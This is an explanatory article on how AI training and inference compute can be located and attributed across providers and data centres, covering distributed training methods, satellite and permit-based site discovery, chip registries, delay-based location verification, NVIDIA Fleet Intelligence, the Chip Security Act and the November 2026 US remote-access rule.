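# Tracking distributed AI training and inference compute across providers and data centres

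## Why AI compute has no fixed address

Tracking AI compute means establishing where the chips behind an AI system are, who is using them and for what. "Compute" means calculation as a resource that companies buy, rent out, meter and run short of. Governments are interested in it because the amount that goes into a model roughly indicates how capable the model might be, and because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to count than software. Tracking is difficult because the work can move between chips in different places. One model can be trained in several buildings on several companies' machines, and the list of machines can change partway through.

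The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these weights. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, software measures the error, and an optimiser (a rule for turning errors into corrections) adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats, often for months. Inference uses the finished weights to answer questions, without changing them. One user's answer does not depend on another's, so a company can spread inference over many small sites. A training run is harder to spread because its machines all update a single set of weights, which they must synchronise at least from time to time.

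Training and inference are no longer clearly separate. Much training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the optimiser strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that such a job can easily run the model forward a thousand times for each pass that corrects the weights. The weight updates and text generation can also happen in different data centres, as they do in one job described in *TensorHub* (2026), a paper on a system for moving weights between machines.

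### From the chip to the customer

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units, NVIDIA's main product) or TPUs (Google's own design). Operators mount them in racks and wire the racks into clusters. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), one rack at the company's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, and the design allows a single network to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

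The name on a data centre is a poor guide to whose jobs run there, because several parties may be involved. A provider rents out accelerators, or access to models running on them, and the tenant is the customer whose job runs there. A reseller may rent capacity in bulk from the provider and rent it out again to tenants, and a separate landlord may own only the building and its power connection. AI laboratories routinely rent compute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, relaying a CNBC report of September 2026, lists their suppliers as hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), data-centre operators and "neoclouds" (younger firms that specialise in GPUs). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly signed for about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia with one neocloud, Nscale, while exploring sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain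 and the Nordic countries. Several users can also share a site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* names OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products as users of the Fairwater network.

### Why one job spreads over several sites

Electricity is the main reason AI compute is spread across sites. Kryś and colleagues put the power draw of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, the supply of about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, lists gas-fired plants in the United States with spare capacity near which a company might build. The largest had about 800 megawatts available. Epoch AI then modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 such sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The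 network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres. Local opposition is another obstacle to very large single sites. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026), an opinion piece, counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

Chip supply is another reason to spread training across sites. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) points out that new generations of chips do not reach every site at once. A developer who can mix generations in one run therefore need not wait for a matching set. Price also gives developers a reason to use capacity that would otherwise stand idle, wherever it is. For university researchers, each public supercomputing centre grants its own allocation of machine time, with a separate queue and expiry date, and no single allocation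 is enough. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) sets out to solve this problem. Training may also span several sites because the data cannot move. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes training across three laboratories of the US nuclear weapons agency, where restricted data never left its home site and only model weights crossed the network.

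Splitting a training run across loosely connected groups of chips also makes it more resilient. In a tightly coupled cluster, one faulty chip can stall all the others, and with enough chips something is always faulty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so the average time between failures was less than a minute. A conventional run that could drop its broken parts and carry on spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for a run split into eight loosely connected groups.

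Epoch AI expects companies to prefer training on one big campus for as long as they can get one, since long links add points of failure, engineering work and permits in several jurisdictions. But some developers already split training runs across sites. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, though the developers have not published the distances between them. Microsoft says that limits on land and power forced it to put its second Fairwater site far from the first, though its account is also an advertisement.

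### How separate sites train one model

Developers usually split training across sites using data parallelism. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and a separate share of the training data. It runs its copy on a batch of that data and computes a gradient, which shows in which direction and how strongly to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The sites exchange and average their gradients, and each applies the average to its own copy, so the copies match again before the next step.

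The chips sit idle during the exchange. In a worked example by Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange takes 1 second, so communication takes a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, the exchange might take 60 seconds. The chips would then compute for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

One solution is to connect the sites with higher-bandwidth links. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so crossing Epoch AI's entire 4,800 km network adds only 24 milliseconds of delay. With enough bandwidth, the sites can still synchronise at every training step. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has tested a similar scheme on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

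The other cure is to talk less. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, whose title is short for "distributed low-communication", let each copy take many steps alone before it synchronises. Call the number of local steps $H$, the number of copies $k$, and the shared weights at the start of round $t$ $\theta^{(t-1)}$. Each copy $i$ starts from those weights, trains on its own data for $H$ steps with an ordinary optimiser, and arrives at its own weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$. The copies then report how far they have drifted, and a second, "outer" optimiser treats the average drift as if it were a gradient:

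$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}-\theta_i^{(t)}\right),\qquad \theta^{(t)}=\mathrm{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)},\,\Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

The outer optimiser that worked best uses momentum, so it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Every copy then receives the new shared weights and trains alone again. With $H=500$, the sites communicate 500 times less than under ordinary data parallelism. In the main experiment, with a model of 150 million parameters and eight copies, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Increasing the interval between synchronisations from 50 steps to 1,000 worsened perplexity by only 2.9%. In the worked example of Kryś and colleagues, synchronising every 500 steps, or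 about every 33 minutes, raises the useful share of time from 6.25% to over 97%.

Those models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and later results do not all agree. Google DeepMind has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as roughly what existing internet connections between data centres can supply. In the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's tests at up to 9 billion parameters, the looser method matched the conventional one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) interprets the research as showing that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Palanciyan and colleagues found a larger loss. Their three-site run ended at a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same model trained at one site, and a two-site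 run took nearly 20 hours, compared with under six at a single site.

The Google results come from a company with excellent networks and a stake in the method. The academic results come from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team finds that the method compares better as models grow. Distance between sites is therefore probably a disadvantage for a well-funded developer, but not enough to rule out training across them. Each site also doesn't need a full copy of the model. *FoMoE* (2026) divides parts of the model among data centres, so an inspector at one of them would find only some of the weights.

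### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy writers often confuse two kinds of training, for which Kryś and colleagues propose the terms "distributed" and "decentralised". Distributed training uses physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator, as with GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses community-contributed hardware with no central coordinating entity. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on volunteers' machines, although they concede that no project was yet fully decentralised. Others use the terms loosely, and Epoch AI calls both kinds "decentralized".

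Whether a workload counts as distributed training depends on how the machines are controlled, not on who owns them. Palanciyan and colleagues used machines belonging to three institutions, but one program handed out the data and merged the results, so theirs was distributed training. This distinction matters for tracking because a coordinating program keeps records and someone runs it.

### Why a job is not like a telephone

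An investigator can trace a telephone number to a line whose owner the telephone company knows, or a server's network address to a connection on some machine, but a training run isn't tied to a particular line or machine. Its continuity depends on its weights, the running state of its optimiser and its place in the data, all of which software can save to disk as a checkpoint. An operator can stop the job, copy the checkpoint to another country, load it onto different chips and continue from the same step. In the Palanciyan experiment, the weights came to 1.32 gibibytes per transfer, less than many films.

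That experiment shows how the location of training can change. Its three machines were Frontier in Tennessee, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. In one run, Frontier and LUMI trained together, then both dropped out and Snellius continued alone. In a run of 23.8 hours, Frontier's first job failed while it held nine blocks of training data, and the coordinator reassigned five to LUMI and four to Frontier's restarted job. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team deliberately varied the number of groups, from four to as many as sixteen, to simulate spare capacity that changes between day and night. The largest expansion cut training time to 62% of the original for the same total compute. Inference is even less tied to a location, because an application calls a single service name that can connect it to any of a large number of machines.

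The organisations that pay for compute and those that benefit from it may also be in different countries from the hardware. Suppose the accelerators are in Norway, a reseller registered in Singapore pays for them, and the model will belong to a laboratory in a third country. An official could verify any one of these facts without learning the other two. Export controls concern the chip's location, a provider's contract binds the paying customer, and a safety regulator mostly wants to know the beneficiary, the party for whom the work runs.

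### Five questions for a tracker

It helps to take the job apart into five questions:

1. Where is the hardware?
2. Who uses it?
3. What is it doing?
4. Which jobs belong together?
5. How much compute do they add up to?

A tracker can answer the first three questions for one site at a time, but the last two need records from every site at once. The schedulers that queue and start jobs at Frontier, LUMI and Snellius each handled only their own machine. The coordinator's ledger covered the whole run, crediting 1,181 of the 2,045 blocks of data to Frontier, 649 to LUMI and 215 to Snellius. Somebody with only Snellius's records would have found about a tenth of the run and no sign of how large the rest was. A single site's share can also be split across many jobs. In the same researchers' idealised projection of a longer run over two sites, LUMI runs 108 separate jobs and Snellius runs 16.

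Several kinds of people might ask these questions, and they start from different records.

| Who asks | Why | Records within reach | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Contracts, abuse, legal duties | Its accounts and payments, job logs, hardware readings, traffic on its own network | Jobs at other providers; the customer behind a reseller |
| Landlord | Billing, safety of the site | Power use, deliveries, physical access | Tenants' jobs and customers |
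| Regulator | Reporting rules, export controls | Permits, company filings, whatever the law compels firms to hand over | Records held abroad; jobs that nobody reported |
| Treaty verifier | Checking a state's declarations | Declarations, satellite images, agreed inspections | Undeclared sites; commercial secrets |
| Outside researcher | Public knowledge | Images, permits, company announcements | Nearly everything inside the building |

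The developer who coordinates the run could answer all five questions, but is also the party under scrutiny. Rules that impose duties on training runs above a set amount of compute depend on the answer to the fifth question, which in turn depends on the fourth. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might notice a divided run from the volume of data its machines exchange and the addresses they exchange it with, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. Epoch AI is less worried about large companies, and argues that compute is easy to track while it sits in a few huge data centres, or in smaller ones on dedicated fibre. That is plausible for the first question, since a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, but it helps much less with the other four.

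## Finding the data centres and chips

Tracking starts with a list of sites and chips and an estimate of how much computing each site can do, because a regulator can't ask what jobs a data centre is running without knowing that it exists. One way to compile the list is to find the buildings, which are large and don't move, and estimate how many chips they hold. The other is to start with the chips as they leave the factory and try to track where they go.

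### Looking for buildings

Epoch AI launched its public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, and has since begun to add sites abroad. Each entry covers one or more buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are within 10 km of each other. The buildings may or may not share a network.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and measure a site. The first hint usually comes from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. In one case, the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Warehouses look like data centres from above, so the researchers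 check for the combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse. They can show roughly when land was cleared and roofs went up, but counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel or finer, and Epoch AI buys or commissions those images. Both kinds go out of date quickly. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an image several months old may be missing a whole building.

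Thermal images show whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage for this. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, that remote infrared sensing can also detect undeclared data centres. The smallest site it can detect depends on the sensor and on where the operator releases the heat. A thermal image shows a site only at the moment of capture, and heat alone does not distinguish an AI data centre from other computing facilities, such as a supercomputer used for climate modelling.

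Permits can reveal a data centre before there is anything to photograph. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and may also include blueprints, an address and the name of the facility's owner. Grid operators are another source. One of them, MISO, reported new large customers in 2024, many of them data centres. Permits should in principle cover even fairly small sites, since those also have backup generators, but only some local governments put them online, and availability varies even more between countries. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, so a tracker relying on permits alone would have counted it too early.

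### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. With $n$ units of capacity $c$ each, the power available to the computing equipment is

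$$P_{\mathrm{IT}}=\frac{n\,c}{k},$$

where $k$ corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building stated a water flow that corresponds to almost exactly the same figure.

The next step converts power into chips:

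$$N=\frac{P_{\mathrm{IT}}}{p\,s\,m}$$

Here $p$ is the rated power of one chip, $s$ accounts for the rest of the server, and $m$, usually 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The researchers often have to guess the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened. They then express the total in "H100-equivalents", the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

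Epoch AI estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, though it tuned its model on some of the reference data behind that estimate. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, and its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausibly high for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources helps. Six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

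As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The estimate is this uncertain even with good images and permits. Some of the missing capacity is in buildings that are hard to assess from outside. A standard Amazon data centre, for example, has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which get less news coverage.

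Microsoft's racks draw nearly 2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, with Epoch AI's usual allowances for other equipment and cooling, even a 100-megawatt site could power more than 30,000 GPUs.

### Sales records and registries

Epoch AI can estimate its own coverage only because it also estimates the world's total chips from sales. The gap between that total and the chips at its listed sites is hardware that somebody bought and Epoch AI has not located. Sales records can include purchases as small as a single server, but they show only the buyer, who may not be the user, and at best a delivery address. They go out of date when the buyer resells or moves the chips, and even an honest buyer takes time to install them (Epoch AI assumes three months).

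Some buyers are dishonest about who they are. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC. If that is right, the sales records included the chips but listed the wrong customer.

A chip registry would extend the sales record past the first sale by listing each chip's identifier, current owner and location. Owners would report each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that treaty verifiers focus on chips in this way, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and distributed training lets many ordinary data centres act as a single large one. Few companies make advanced chips, so verifiers can start at the factory. They would locate each chip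 once and then monitor it.

Inspectors can use low-tech methods to monitor a declared data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to admit each other's inspectors, but that agreement would be hard to reach. Without inspections or a similar check, a registry relies on chip owners to report truthfully and keep their reports up to date.

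### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification lets a verifier check a registry entry from a distance. Satellite positioning may look like the natural tool, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals are open to forgery and often don't penetrate the walls of a data centre. The leading alternative measures delay:

1. A "landmark" server, in a place the verifier is sure of, sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
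2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. A valid one shows that the holder of the key replied, and did so after the challenge arrived.
4. The landmark converts the time between challenge and reply into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km of fibre per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes. The signal has to go out and come back. If $T$ is the round-trip time and $q$ the processing time that the verifier can be certain of, the distance $d$ satisfies

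$$d\le\frac{200\ \mathrm{km/ms}\times(T-q)}{2}$$

If a signal takes 10 ms to travel through fibre from a landmark to a chip and back, with no allowance for processing time, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A stricter verifier might use the full speed of light to allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

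A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because indirect cable routes, queues at routers and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the queueing delay but not the signing time. The 10 ms reply puts the chip within 1,000 km, or within 800 km if the verifier knows that signing takes at least 2 ms.

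More landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie inside every circle. If two landmarks 1,200 km apart receive replies in 8 and 6 ms, their circles have radii of 800 and 600 km and overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 710 km long. A third landmark off to one side could shorten the lens. If unexplained processing adds 2 ms to both replies, the radii grow to 1,000 and 800 km, and the lens becomes 600 km wide and about 1,320 km long.

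*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only version of this method looked feasible in the near term and would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They suggested combining it with a central registry. Developers have since demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays, at third hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is precise to about 20 miles at best. A radius of 20 miles (32 km) corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so achieving that precision would require a nearby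 landmark and almost no processing delay. It would easily be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

A demonstration with a willing owner doesn't establish how well the check would work against a hostile government. Strictly speaking, the test locates the chip's private key, which Scher and Thiergart identify as the main weakness because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Ansari would settle for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, and thinks perfect protection is the wrong standard.

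Chips that are switched off can't respond to delay checks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is also when they might be diverted. It suggests using the checks to flag anomalies, then following up with an inspection in person or by video, though an owner can stage a video.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

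NVIDIA now offers a commercial service, Fleet Intelligence, that includes location checks. An operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends readings to a central dashboard. According to Converge Digest, the service records data from the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them, as well as network, power and temperature data. It also keeps a history and an inventory of the fleet. The program can read a server's configuration but can't change it. TechInformed, citing a Reuters report from before the launch, says the software would estimate which country the hardware is in, based partly on how long it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers.

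NVIDIA supports three generations of GPU in the service but offers attestation, the signed proof of identity, only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service provides no such proof for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the chip on which others have shown that delay checks can work.

Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025 as a voluntary tool, and Tom's Hardware noted at the time that this limited its use against smugglers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. NVIDIA said the tool already covered over 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, Microsoft designed a single network, Fairwater, to connect hundreds of thousands. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside NVIDIA has checked the coverage figure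 and that the company gave neither a start date nor a list of the models covered. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalties.

Customers may have their own reasons to join. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at one NVIDIA partner with business in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. But the requirement applies to only one class of NVIDIA's customers and doesn't cover other makers' chips.

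### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would make such checks a legal requirement. It was introduced in the House in May 2025, and a committee had voted 42 to 0 in its favour by March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The rule would therefore cover chips already abroad only when they changed hands or crossed a border.

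Besides timed replies, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that timed replies are the hardest of these options to evade, and CSET concluded in September that they were also the cheapest. The bill does not require a kill switch for turning off diverted chips, according to its text as quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill.

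The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. Two weeks later, however, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account more believable, at least for locating chips by country.

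The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act by 11 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed people told Eastland, for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last committee chairman whose consent the Act needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final text. Congress had not yet passed the package when she wrote, but the Act was likely to become law.

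### Whether large projects can stay hidden

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two compute governance researchers, think fears about training across several sites are overstated, according to Transformer. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to supply a frontier training run, even one spread over several locations, and that governments can follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Each site would still be too big to hide. Smaller sites would need large amounts of new fibre between them, and people would notice the construction. One analyst quoted in the same article estimates that Microsoft's deals with fibre companies are worth more than $10 billion.

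This is persuasive for today's leading companies, which have no reason to hide their buildings and often advertise them, but less so for a developer with something to conceal. Scher and Thiergart expect a treaty against large training runs to push violators towards covert, highly distributed ones, and they suggest that verifiers may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. With the same allowances as before, 5,000 of Microsoft's GPUs would need about 15 megawatts, far below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes sparse.

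The argument from fibre has also lost some force. Google DeepMind trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links with roughly the capacity that data centres already have, and Transformer's article concedes that reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips, might remove the need for both large buildings and large cables. A dozen big buyers are still easy to list, but tracking everyone else requires records of individual chips, and those records are poorest for chips sold before anyone thought of tracking them.

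### What a complete inventory would leave out

Even a perfect inventory of data centres and chips would not identify their users. Epoch AI says that after fully analysing a site it sometimes still doesn't know who uses it, or how much of it, because rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. Timed replies from chips don't help, since a tenant can use them from anywhere. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access is meant to narrow this gap. A chip that answers every challenge from Malaysia may be used all year by a company on another continent, and its registry entry would be the same whether it was training a model or generating a chatbot's replies.

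## Establishing who uses the compute

Attribution means identifying the person or organisation for whom a workload runs. It depends more on contracts, payments and company registers than on anything an inspector could find in the data centre.

The US government cares who uses the compute largely because of China. In the mid-2020s, companies headquartered there could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, as an article in the National Law Review (2026) explains. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, INF Tech rented 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs through an Indonesian data centre,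 and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider, Datasection.

### From the chip's owner to the ultimate parent

A data centre can involve more parties than a landlord and a tenant. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a US rule, since rescinded, that allowed for the possibility that different companies would own the building, guard it, own the servers, secure the computer systems and use the compute.

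Suppose a Malaysian landlord houses servers that belong to a Japanese provider. The provider rents 1,000 GPUs to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents 300 of them to a start-up in Thailand. The start-up's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, is in Shenzhen. Each record names only the next party. The lease names the provider, the provider's invoices name the reseller, and the reseller's contract names the start-up. The Shenzhen company appears only in a register of shareholders, or in several registers if there are holding companies in between. An investigator can follow the chain if everyone has kept honest records, but has to get them from four countries.

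| Party | Records that identify it | What those records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Invoice, delivery address, export papers | Anyone who rents the chips later |
| Landlord | Lease, power bills, visitor logs | Remote users of the tenants' servers |
| Reseller | Its contract with the provider, payments | The reseller's own customers |
| Tenant | Account details, payments, log-ins | A client for whom the tenant trains or runs a model |
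| Ultimate parent | Company registers, annual accounts | Owners behind nominees or in closed registers |

Data centre landlords have had little reason to check who uses the servers beyond the tenant named on the lease. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, writes that operators who only hosted other people's GPU servers may have assumed that export controls didn't concern them. He warns that the controls stay with the hardware permanently, so an operator may be liable for a sanctioned user who gains access through a tenant or sub-tenant. He advises operators to know which GPUs are in the building, who owns them, who has access to them and for what purpose.

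A different difficulty is that a provider may not know who a reseller's customers are. The provider in the example has one customer with 1,000 GPUs, and its job logs may show hundreds of jobs under that account without showing that they belong to different companies. The provider can ask the reseller for names, but the customer list is a commercial secret, and the provider may well be competing for the same customers.

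Even with every customer's name, an investigator still has to connect each name to particular chips at particular times. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that customers may share hardware and that workloads may move between connected sites. An investigator with a server's serial number would therefore need the provider's record of who was using that server at the time. Providers keep usage records for billing, but these may not identify the machine, because a bill needs only the quantity of GPU time.

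### What Heim and colleagues ask of providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. They propose four roles:

- A securer protects customers' models and data from theft, and helps protect large AI services from attack.
- A record keeper stores high-level information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can connect an account to a real person or company after an incident.
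- A verifier checks customers' identities and some of their claims, for example whether a customer whose training run passed a reporting threshold did report it.
- An enforcer limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

Record keeping is separate from verification, and a record of a false name is of little use. The provider has to check the name against evidence such as a passport, a company register or the source of the payments. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as a third duty. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only when legally required.

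Other industries already work this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and some governments make telephone and internet companies retain data on their customers' activities. Banks are probably the closest parallel. International anti-money-laundering standards require them to verify who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit money flows. The US government now wants data centres to carry out the "know your customer" (KYC) checks used in banking.

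Heim and colleagues also count companies that supply their own compute, such as Meta, as providers. Otherwise an AI company could escape the rules by calling its usage internal. But such a company would be verifying itself. Establishing who uses the compute is then trivial, but someone from outside would need to check the company's other claims.

### Privacy and commercial objections

A company that rents GPUs to train a model usually doesn't want its provider to examine its code or data. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably estimate how much compute a job used, and whether it was a large training run, from the billing information and basic technical data on hardware use that they already have. They concede that answering more detailed questions, such as what data a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, currently requires direct access to the customer's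 code and data. Confidential computing would let a customer prove such facts without revealing the rest, but it needs more research.

This answer is fairly good for workloads but weaker for identity, because a billing system records who paid but not who owns the payer. To learn that, a provider has to collect and secure new documents, some of them about shareholders or its customers' customers. Most of the loss of privacy from attribution comes from those files.

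The commercial objections concern competition and lost business. A few large cloud companies have close ties to leading AI developers, and competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already investigating those ties when the paper came out. New duties might favour these companies further, since they can afford compliance departments. Heim and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because their proposal would cover only providers able to support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

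Customers might also move to countries with laxer rules, and foreign governments might be reluctant to rent from a provider that keeps records for the US government. Heim and colleagues largely accept this, saying that their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. They suggest that privacy standards written by the industry might help to build trust, but leave open how to persuade other countries to join.

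The reply about competition depends on a high threshold, but the rule that the United States has now adopted sets a low one. A provider also can't tell which customers count towards that threshold without first checking who owns them.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments and may still revise it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

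Until then, BIS had treated renting out compute as outside its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad, and a customer who logs in to a remote computer receives none of these. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the 2009 opinion meant that providers didn't have to ask customers their nationality.

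The new rule concerns advanced chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports or re-exports these items, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the items will go to a data centre that gives "covered" companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power. A company is covered if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case.

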